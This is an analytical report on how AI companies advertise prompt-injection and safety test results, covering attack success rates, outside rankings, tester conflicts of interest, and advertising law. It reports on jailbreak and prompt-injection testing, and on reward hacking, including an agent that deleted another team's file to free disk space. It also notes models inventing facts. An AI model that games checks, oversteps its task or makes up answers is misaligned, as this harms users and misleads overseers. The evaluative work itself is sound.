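Cherny described Opus 5 as Anthropic's "least prompt injectable model yet". In the system card, Anthropic claimed only that it was the most robust "Opus-class" model. The card's results support the narrower claim but not Cherny's. All figures below are for models with extended thinking and no extra safeguards. The first row gives the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts, and the others give the share of all attempts that succeeded.

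| Test | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection | 2.0% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Coding | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% | 7.03% |
| Operating a computer | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% | 7.14% |
| Browsing the web | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% | 31.5% |

Opus 5 did best on two of the four tests, and Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, did best on the other two. Mythos 5 is a more extreme case. At its release in June, Anthropic reported that it had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Its later score of 2.6 percent was consistent with that, but nearly a third of attacks on it succeeded in the browser test. Anthropic's statement was true, but it would have badly misled a customer who chose Mythos 5 for browsing because of the Gray Swan result and used it without safeguards.

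The failure rate in the coding test also depends on whether one counts attempts or tasks. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 tasks. Against Opus 5, 0.56 percent of attempts worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once on 13 of the tasks, or about a third. Anthropic printed both figures side by side.

Two tests can differ even when they share a name and an attempt count. Anthropic used Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, Shade, for the coding tests of both Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, with 200 attempts each time. With extended thinking, the attack success rate was 10 percent for Opus 4.5 and 13 out of 40, or 32.5 percent, for Opus 5. Shade learns from earlier attacks, so the higher rate more likely reflects a stronger attacker than a less secure model. If a test had become weaker, readers could just as easily mistake a lower rate for an improvement in the model.

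### Zero percent with every safeguard on

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on zero successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic got that result with "auto mode" on, which checks material coming into the model and blocks dangerous actions. With no safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios with extended thinking and 15 without it.

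Most of the reduction in failures came from the safeguards. The previous model, Opus 4.8, failed in 81 scenarios with extended thinking and no safeguards, but in only one with auto mode on. Opus 5 reduced that one failure to none, which is too small a difference to show that it solved any problem Opus 4.8 had not. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent, even if the scenarios are typical of real use.

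Some customers use neither of the two tested set-ups. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, which always checks incoming material but doesn't always use auto mode. Without auto mode, Cowork has more protection than the unprotected model but less than the full set-up. Anthropic left this middle option out of the browser test, explaining that it wanted to compare the unprotected model with its safest configuration. That comparison is useful for research, but it doesn't give customers without auto mode a result for the set-up they use.

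Anthropic also left some less flattering results out of the announcement. The announcement reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rates of deceptive behaviour in Anthropic's audit. Anthropic disclosed only in the system card that Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. The card also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Coverage in The Next Web emphasised the same results as the announcement but made clear that the audit was Anthropic's own.

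### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have said

Anthropic gets most of the scrutiny here because its claims about prompt injection are the best documented. This does not imply that its claims are worse than its competitors', since a company that publishes detailed results gives critics more to examine than one that only describes its defences.

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and it approved METR's report on how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. But OpenAI's own reporting has had gaps. When the testing firm Promptfoo tried to get GPT-5.2 to break its rules, its attempts succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at baseline and 78.5 percent of the time in conversations with several turns. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card has no equivalent figures. These attacks came from the user and not from hidden instructions, so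 the rates can't be compared with Anthropic's, but they show how much a company can leave out by reporting only how its model handles a single message.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* covers defences at Google and Microsoft. Google describes automated systems that detect and respond to threats. Microsoft separates untrusted text from the user's instructions and has developed FIDES, which controls where information can flow. The aim is to rule out some attacks altogether instead of making them less likely. An attack success rate may be the wrong way to judge a system like FIDES, because what matters is which actions it covers and what it stops the agent from doing. A buyer would still need an outside test to find out whether it works as designed.

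Companies that don't advertise their prompt injection results may still find them in a competitor's documents. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives attack success rates after 15 attempts for three versions of GPT-5.6, from 20.0 to 43.9 percent, and for Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5 percent. Buyers can learn more this way than from each company's own announcements, but the winner chose the comparison. AMTSO gives antivirus vendors that take part in its tests a right of reply, which OpenAI and Meta don't have in Anthropic's system card.

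## Who ranks AI safety and who pays, 2026

A vendor that quotes an outside ranking instead of its own system card avoids the objection that it chose the comparison it won. Four organisations published such rankings in the second half of 2026: the nonprofits Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, and the companies Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis. Each had to devise its own criteria. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

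### A C+ for the best company

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Only four indicators are benchmarks of how models behave. Most of the others concern what a company has published, promised or set up, such as its whistleblowing policy, so a grade reflects the company more than its models.

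Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The letters make some small differences look large. On the US scale the institute uses, a C+ starts at 2.3 points and a B− at 2.7. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Anthropic 2.66, so each missed a higher letter by a few hundredths of a point. If the overall score is a plain average of 42 grades, one from each of seven reviewers in each of six domains, raising three of them by one step would have given OpenAI a C+, the same as Anthropic. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

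A vendor can also quote its rank without its grade. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), a critical article about military uses of AI, called Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world" based on this index. OpenAI could advertise first place in risk assessment, although its grade there was a C+, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's.

Vendors have little influence over the index beyond answering the institute's survey, which five of the nine did. The institute's position is the more likely source of bias. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Strict reviewers would lower every grade without changing the ranking, but reviewers might also prefer companies that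 talk about catastrophe the way they do, which would change the ranking. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), arguing that businesses can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some force, because one indicator covers protecting a model's safeguards from further training, which is very hard for a vendor that gives the model away. But Alibaba Cloud also releases open-weight models, and it scored 0.87 to Mistral's 0.33. Mistral could have published a safety framework and a governance structure, as the institute recommends, without changing how it releases its models. It also did not answer the survey, and taking part is itself an indicator.

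### What it costs to break a model

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak" for each model. It defines this as a reusable attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking.

Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every area tested, cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Because that estimate is only a lower bound, the ranking doesn't show which of the two is harder to break. It also doesn't show how either would hold up against a more skilled attacker. The headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, and for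 some models expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a minimum standard built entirely from defences that AI developers already use. This shows that the standard is achievable, but it also means that the leading vendors' existing practice determines the standard. FAR.AI also works with the companies it ranks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, discloses that FAR.AI tests models for developers before release. It is unclear whether developers pay for this work.

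### Gray Swan's tracker and Gray Swan's customers

Gray Swan, whose prompt injection tests Anthropic has cited since 2025, launched its own public ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December. Its 17 benchmarks cover dangers such as help with chemical weapons, manipulation of users, and agents that cheat on their tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private and offers press kits with charts and logos for each model report.

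Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that the company has more than 20 customers, including leading AI labs. Some of what it sells is meant for publicity. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers labs findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The company also sells software that protects AI systems in use, according to its *Research-First AI Security*. It therefore has a commercial reason to please the labs that buy its evaluations, but also one to show that their models need protecting.

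Gray Swan's closest tie is to OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan co-founder, chairs the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Fortune (2025) reported that he would have the right to attend all board meetings of OpenAI's for-profit company and to see information about its safety decisions. When Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, the company disclosed his role at Gray Swan. But Faisal's article doesn't mention his position at OpenAI when it quotes him on the tracker's results, which put OpenAI's models first for not cheating.

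The published results show no consistent favouritism. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks, yet attackers given 15 attempts at Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3 percent of the time. The day after the launch, Gray Swan added results for a version of that model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The label suggests that Gray Swan modified the model, in which case it now has an entry in its own ranking. Gray Swan also added a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark, so Meta probably contributed to that test.

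### One cheating run in 125

The cheating benchmark measures "reward hacking", which means satisfying whatever checks the work without doing the work properly. In Faisal's example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lowest of 20 models, at 0.8 percent. Anthropic's best models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both scored 4.1 percent. The number of runs is too small to support an advertisement saying that Claude cheats five times as often as Astra.

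Gray Swan defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that it ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, that makes 25 × 5 = 125 runs, and 0.8 percent is exactly one of them. (Faisal writes that Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios, but a single scenario is already 4 percent of 25.)

A count of 125 runs is a reasonable starting point, but the true number must be somewhat higher. With exactly 125, every score would be a multiple of 0.8, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1. Some scenarios therefore have more than one variant.

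To find the range of true cheating rates consistent with one cheating run in 125, let p be the chance of cheating on any run, and assume for now that the runs are independent. The upper end of a 95 percent range is the value of p at which a result of one or none would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^125 + 125p(1 − p)^124 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 4.4 percent.

The lower end is the value at which even one cheating run would be that unlikely:

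1 − (1 − p)^125 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.02 percent.

The same method gives ranges for other models, after rounding each score to a whole number of runs.

| Model | Published score | Cheating runs out of 125 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 | 0.02% to 4.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 5 | 1.3% to 9.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 10 | 3.9% to 14.2% |

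Gray Swan's own range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, close to the one calculated here. If there were really 250 runs, Astra's score would mean that two of them involved cheating, and its range would narrow to between 0.1 and 2.9 percent.

Overlapping ranges don't prove that two models are equal, so it is better to compare the models directly. In 250 combined runs, Astra cheated once and Opus 5.5 cheated five times. If both models were equally likely to cheat, six cheating runs would split at least this unevenly about 21 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. For Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated once and ten times, the corresponding figure is 1 percent. The test therefore gives fairly good evidence that Astra cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon, but only weak evidence that it cheats less than Opus 5.5. Gray Swan would need about three times as many runs to reliably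 distinguish scores of 0.8 and 4.1 percent.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. Five runs of one task therefore give much less evidence than runs of five different tasks. A model that cheated in all five runs of one scenario and no others would score 4.0 percent, and all the evidence against it would come from a single task. Arena's first safety ranking of AI agents, published on 3 December, gave each model 735 dangerous requests, five times each. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2 percent of runs. It complied at least once with 68.3 percent of the requests, well below the 95 percent that independent runs would give. Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent.

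### How Artificial Analysis built its index

Artificial Analysis, best known for ranking models on intelligence, speed and price, launched its Safety Index on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. The index combines four public tests with one the company wrote, and measures how often a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It comes with a taxonomy of risks that the company developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists another 24 supporters, including model developers, security firms, MITRE and Gray Swan. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are not on the list.

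Nvidia and Microsoft both release models, and they helped classify the risks on which buyers will judge them and their competitors. Scale AI, another supporter, created FORTRESS, one of the five tests. Nvidia and IBM were also launch partners in September for a cybersecurity index that Artificial Analysis (2026) built partly from benchmarks contributed by partners. The company calls its work independent in *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, where it also offers a tool for building custom benchmarks. It is unclear whether any partner paid towards the Safety Index.

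#### How much a refusal counts

Artificial Analysis rewards models for answering harmless requests, much as antivirus labs count false alarms. It combines this measure with refusals of harmful requests in a weighted average, and gives the refusals more weight because the harms are so serious. Scale AI's FORTRESS instead reports separate scores for risk and needless refusals.

The weight given to refusing harmful requests can decide which model wins. Suppose model A refuses 99 percent of harmful requests and answers 80 percent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90 percent and answers 97 percent. With equal weights, B wins by 93.5 to 89.5. If refusals count double, A wins by 92.7 to 92.3. Any extra weight on refusals favours vendors of strict models over those whose models answer more freely.

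That choice is defensible for these harms, since helping someone build a weapon is far worse than refusing to help a chemistry student. But a hospital or a security firm, whose ordinary questions often sound dangerous, might prefer model B.

#### What the index leaves out

The taxonomy has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index covers only parts of cybersecurity and content, including hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons. Artificial Analysis says it began with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that its industry partners considered most worrying. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It plans to add these areas later.

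Starting with the clearest cases makes the scores easier to defend and also helps any vendor whose model is weak in the other areas. Gray Swan's tracker scores Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 30.7 percent for "dark patterns" (manipulative ways of steering users) and 17.0 percent for sycophancy, where lower is better. Neither problem would lower a model's place on the Safety Index.

The first version also excludes harmful actions by agents, which benefits vendors whose models decline a request but act on it anyway. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5 percent of cases in Arena's test, the model eventually refused but had already taken some action.

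#### Open-weight models without filters

Many AI services add safety classifiers to a model, separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their vendors' services, with whatever protections those include. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without classifiers because, it says, the test should simulate a motivated attacker, and an attacker who downloads a model doesn't need to install a filter.

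This favours companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic over Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also works against Nvidia, which helped develop the taxonomy but releases its Nemotron models with open weights. The effect could be large, since Mistral Large's AILuminate grade rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested it with a filter. A business that buys an open-weight model from a hosting company that uses filters would get a safer product than the index suggests.

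Artificial Analysis's index may understate the risk that open-weight models pose to the public. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that attackers can probably remove the built-in safeguards of any open-weight model. Artificial Analysis removes the filters but leaves the model's refusal training in place, so its test doesn't show the worst an attacker could do or the protection a careful customer would get.

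The company also publishes a separate chart for open-weight models, which avoids the unequal comparison. Arena avoided it too, because all 15 models it tested were open-weight. It plans to test closed models next. Until then, an open-weight vendor can advertise a high place in Arena's ranking without being compared with OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Security firms and paid verification

Companies that sell security products also publish test results for AI models. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank models partly by how well they withstand common attacks. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco and found vulnerabilities in all of them. A security firm has more to sell when models look unsafe, so its incentive differs from that of a tester whose customers are AI labs. This incentive doesn't make the findings wrong, and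 if such a firm reported a low rate of successful attacks, the result would be especially convincing.

These rankings give vendors more results to choose from. xAI has an obvious reason to quote F5, which places Grok 4.7 High third, ahead of Claude Opus 5. On Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent, the second worst of 20 models, while Opus 5 scored 14.1 percent. Both results can be right, because resisting an attacker and working honestly when there is no attacker are different abilities.

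UL Solutions, best known for certifying electrical products, checks claims that its clients, the vendors, want to advertise. Its *AI Model Transparency Marketing Claim Verification* scores products out of 100 and gives those above 50 a rating from Silver to Diamond. Lenovo became the first maker of AI computers to earn a Diamond. The score mainly reflects how well a company describes its training data, the design of its system and how it obtains users' consent. A company could disclose all of that in full and its product could still give dangerous advice, so a Diamond rating doesn't show that a product is safe.

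### Four kinds of independence

All these testers can call themselves independent, but the word covers at least four different things.

A tester is financially independent if it doesn't depend on income from the vendors it tests. A nonprofit can lack this independence, and a company can have it for one project but not for the business as a whole. Gray Swan, for example, funds its tracker itself but still needs AI labs as customers. A rule that covers only payments for the test would also leave out Kolter's position at OpenAI, which is a conflict of interest even if OpenAI never pays Gray Swan.

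A tester has independent access if it can test a model without the vendor's permission and without the vendor watching. When a tester uses the vendor's service, the vendor might record the questions and train on them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes a commitment by companies not to store or analyse test data without the evaluators' permission. It also cites Anthropic's statement that its external evaluators use a setting that prevents the company from keeping data.

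Independence in design means that vendors don't decide which harms count, how to score them or which set-up to test. Artificial Analysis gave up some of this independence by developing its taxonomy with Nvidia and Microsoft, while the Future of Life Institute gave up almost none.

Finally, a tester is independent in publication if it can release bad results without the vendor's approval. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe confidentiality agreements that prevent researchers from publicly disclosing weaknesses they find. A tester whose public ranking is fully independent can still have no such freedom when it works privately for the same companies.

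### What vendor ties are worth

The best argument for working with vendors is the access they can give testers. METR could test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards and read the model's raw reasoning only because OpenAI provided both. A tester that refused all contact with vendors would have to wait until the model was released and customers were already using it. Vendors also see how people misuse their products and know which defences are practical. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that governments should use this expertise from the start while keeping authority over the requirements, and that independent testers should check companies' internal evaluations.

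However, vendors can influence a test without anyone falsifying a score. A tester that needs their business may hesitate to add a benchmark on which its largest customer would do badly. Partners may sincerely believe that the most important harms are the ones their models handle well. There have been warnings of both kinds: vendors far outnumbered testers in the group that wrote AMTSO's antivirus standard, and Epoch AI was slow to disclose that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

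The four kinds of dependence differ in how harmful they are. Outsiders can partly make up for a financial tie by checking the data, which Gray Swan publishes free for each model and environment. They can also repeat a test on a model that is already public. Influence over design is harder to detect, because every published number may be correct even though the test omits a question that would have produced a damaging result. Control over publication is the most serious, because outsiders cannot check a result they don't know exists.

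Microsoft's distinction between expertise and authority is therefore useful for rankings too. Vendors can suggest harms to test for, supply models and point out errors, as long as the tester makes the final decisions and explains them. Artificial Analysis has explained its main choices, including one that hurts Nvidia, but not who made the final decisions on the taxonomy. Nemotron's poor result on Gray Swan's prompt injection test is some evidence that a vendor's partnership doesn't guarantee a good score. Results on the 12 benchmarks Gray Swan is developing with Nvidia will be stronger evidence either way, because Nvidia will have helped design them.

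## When a safety claim breaks the law

Testers can withdraw an award or, like MLCommons, enforce their trademark terms, but governments can also fine a vendor for misleading customers, whether or not the tester objects. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general are mainly responsible for this, and they apply the same advertising law to AI companies as to other companies. Newer laws written for AI developers cover fewer claims, mostly about catastrophes.

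### When a true result is deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. State laws are similar. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes a test that also covers omissions and is based on how a reasonable consumer would be affected.

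The FTC judges the overall impression an advertisement gives, so a true statement can be deceptive. In the classic example, *Reader's Digest* published independent laboratory measurements of several cigarette brands in 1942 and concluded that the differences were too small to matter. Old Gold had the lowest nicotine and tar figures by a trivial margin, and its maker, Lorillard, advertised the ranking. The FTC ordered Lorillard to stop, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 1950, calling it a well-known method of deception to tell less than the whole truth (*P. Lorillard Co. v. FTC*).

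An AI company could make the same mistake with a close ranking. OpenAI could truthfully advertise that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude on Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, but the advertisement could still be deceptive because the lead may be due to luck.

The FTC generally doesn't accept fine print as a cure for a misleading headline, so a vendor can't rely on a caveat deep in a system card. Aiming an advertisement at professionals can help the vendor, because the FTC then considers how a reasonable member of that profession would read it. A security engineer may know that "100 percent" in a MITRE evaluation can refer to several different counts, while the owner of a small shop probably doesn't.

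The law also gives vendors some reason to prefer slogans to numbers, although numbers are more useful to buyers. It treats general praise that nobody could measure as "puffery", and a company that calls itself dedicated to safety may be able to defend that claim as puffery. Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model is specific enough to check, so it is less likely to qualify.

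A vendor takes even less legal risk by not mentioning a test at all, because advertising law usually doesn't require it to reveal how it did. If a vendor advertises the one test it won out of ten, a challenger would have to argue, as the FTC did with Lorillard, that the advertisement implies more than that one win. That argument is much easier to make if the vendor claims to be "the safest" than if it only names the test and its rank.

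### Evidence before the advertisement

A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. A claim can break this rule even if later tests show it was true.

If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, the company must have at least that much proof. Naming an independent tester can therefore raise the standard a vendor has to meet. A vendor that writes "independent tests show our model is the safest" needs tests that show this, and first place on a single benchmark would hardly be enough.

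The rule also applies to claims that go beyond the published data, such as Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.5. If someone challenged that claim, Anthropic would have to show either that it had evidence about the frontier models missing from its chart or that reasonable buyers would take "frontier model" to mean only the few it tested.

The FTC's endorsement guides give the example of a drug company that pays for a study designed and run by an outside organisation. An advertisement that cites the findings should disclose the payment, because readers might give the findings less weight if they knew about it. The guides explain how the FTC interprets the law and aren't binding in themselves. OpenAI's use of FrontierMath, a benchmark it had paid for, raises a similar problem, although OpenAI funded the test questions and not a study of its model.

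Competitors can also sue, under the federal Lanham Act. If an advertisement is literally false, the competitor doesn't have to prove that buyers were misled. If it is true but misleading, the competitor usually needs a survey or other evidence of how buyers understood it. True but misleading claims are therefore more expensive to challenge than false ones, and vendors seem to use them far more often.

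### IntelliVision and the government's face recognition tests

The FTC has already used outside test results against a company selling AI. IntelliVision, a San Jose company, made face recognition software that let people unlock home security panels. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, it promised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website and said in presentations to manufacturers and other business customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The case suggests that an AI company can't avoid FTC action just by selling to other companies.

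IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST's published results showed that the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. They also showed that IntelliVision's algorithms weren't among the 100 best on false non-match rate, which is how often software fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person.

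That was only one of NIST's measures. Biometric Update reports that an algorithm IntelliVision entered in a different NIST test ranked 74th in one category and 95th in another. Even ranking 74th would not have supported IntelliVision's claim. The FTC had also chosen a measure on which the company looked bad, but its complaint named the measure and gave it only as an example. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) was less careful, describing the software as "not even among the top hundred" without naming the measure.

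The FTC alleged that IntelliVision made false or misleading claims about its software's accuracy and about having trained it on millions of faces. The company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The FTC also alleged that the claims about bias, and a claim that no photo or video could fool the software, were false or that IntelliVision lacked the evidence for them. The FTC could therefore bring those charges without proving how biased the software was.

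IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) dates the order to 8 January 2025 and gives its term as 20 years. The order imposes no fine, but the FTC says each later violation could cost up to $51,744.

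#### What the order demands of a test

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars IntelliVision from making claims about its software's accuracy or lack of bias unless the company has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. The testing must draw on the expertise of professionals in the field, qualified people must conduct and evaluate it objectively, and experts must generally accept that the method gives accurate and reliable results.

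The order binds only IntelliVision, but other vendors can learn from it what the FTC considers adequate. Many AI safety benchmarks might not meet that standard, because many of the definitions in Bean and colleagues' review were contested. A vendor could more easily defend a narrow claim, such as an attack success rate on a named test after 15 attempts, than a general claim that its model is safe.

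The order also addresses selective reporting. IntelliVision must document the dates, methods and results of the tests it relies on. For five years after it last makes a claim, it must also keep any other test in its possession that contradicts the claim or casts doubt on it. If it relies on an outside tester and can't get the full documentation, it must keep whatever it can reasonably obtain. The FTC can demand these records on ten days' notice. An AI company under a similar order couldn't delete the scores of 26 private variants and keep the best one. But IntelliVision doesn't have to publish any of these records, so buyers still see only what it chooses to advertise.

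### Tesla and the five-star cars

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, crash-tests cars and awards them up to five stars. In 2018 Tesla's Model 3 got five stars overall and in each type of test. On 7 October Tesla wrote on its blog that the tests showed the Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car the agency had ever tested.

NHTSA replied that it doesn't rank cars with the same rating, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Takes Exception to Tesla's Safety Boast* (2018). It also warns against words such as "safest" and "perfect" in its guidelines for advertising the ratings. On 17 October its chief counsel, Jonathan Morrison, sent Tesla a cease-and-desist letter. CBS News quoted him as writing that it was "impossible to say" from the frontal crash results or overall scores whether the Model 3 was safer than other five-star cars.

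One reason is weight. In the frontal test, NHTSA crashes each car into a fixed barrier, which is like hitting another car of the same weight. A light car and a heavy one can get the same result even though people in the light one would be at greater risk if the two collided. The Drive's *NHTSA Wants Tesla to Stop Telling Customers 'Misleading' Safety Information* reports that Morrison objected to comparisons between cars whose weights differed by more than 250 pounds.

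NHTSA objected to the conclusion Tesla drew from the tests. Tesla had turned a rating into a ranking, much as security vendors turned MITRE's data into scores. A Tesla lawyer replied that it was "incorrect" to say the company had broken the guidelines, according to a copy of The Verge's report.

The agency was less patient because it had dealt with Tesla before. In 2013 Tesla had advertised 5.4 stars for its Model S, although the scale stops at five. Green Car Reports writes that this time Morrison referred the matter to the FTC's consumer protection bureau, which isn't a finding that Tesla broke the law. CBS News found the claim still on Tesla's website in August 2019, ten months after the letter, despite the agency's written advertising rules.

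### Laws written for AI developers

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

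A false claim that a model refuses to help make nerve gas could therefore break SB 53. A false claim about political bias or advice to teenagers normally wouldn't, though California's ordinary consumer law would still apply. A claim about prompt injection attacks would probably be outside SB 53 if it concerned a shopping assistant, but might be covered if it concerned agents that control a power grid.

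Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't require developers to name the evaluators, publish their reports or disclose who paid. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

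The first public accusation under SB 53, which makes a company's own safety commitments enforceable, came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the claim, which concerns its safeguards, not an advertised test result.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to SB 53, and it also covers large developers' false statements about severe risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

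#### European rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mainly covers what companies tell regulators, and has little to do with advertising. The code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The code's safety chapter covers only models that pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to send the Commission a report on each model. They have to publish a summary only where the public needs it to assess or reduce those risks.

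Europe's general consumer law is more useful to buyers. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers advertisements that are likely to deceive the average consumer, even if they are factually correct. It lists the results of product tests among the things a company can mislead people about. It also covers leaving out information consumers need to make a decision.

The directive bans companies outright from displaying a quality mark without authorisation or falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved or endorsed their product. It also bans them from advertising a genuine approval without complying with its terms. This could make some testers' private rules legally enforceable, but only for claims that amount to an approval or endorsement. A vendor that accurately quotes an AILuminate grade is probably not claiming either, since MLCommons insists that its grades aren't endorsements.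 A vendor that turned the grade into a "certified safe" badge would be more likely to break the law.

That directive protects consumers. A separate directive on misleading and comparative advertising also protects businesses. It requires comparisons with competitors to use relevant, verifiable and representative features. A vendor that compared models on one unusually favourable benchmark might struggle to show that the result was representative.

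| Rule | Claims covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Ordinary marketing, including to businesses | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and their management | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Severe risks from large developers' models | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Reports on systemic risks, not advertising | Voluntary |
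| EU consumer and comparative advertising law | Ordinary marketing | In force |

### The states against OpenAI

In 2026, state attorneys general began suing OpenAI over its safety claims. OpenAI has not yet answered their allegations at trial.

Florida was the first to sue, on 1 June. It alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and had gone through adequate safety testing. The Florida Attorney General cites the 2024 launch of GPT-4o, when OpenAI allegedly replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation to release the model a day before a Google launch. Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In September the state also asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert.

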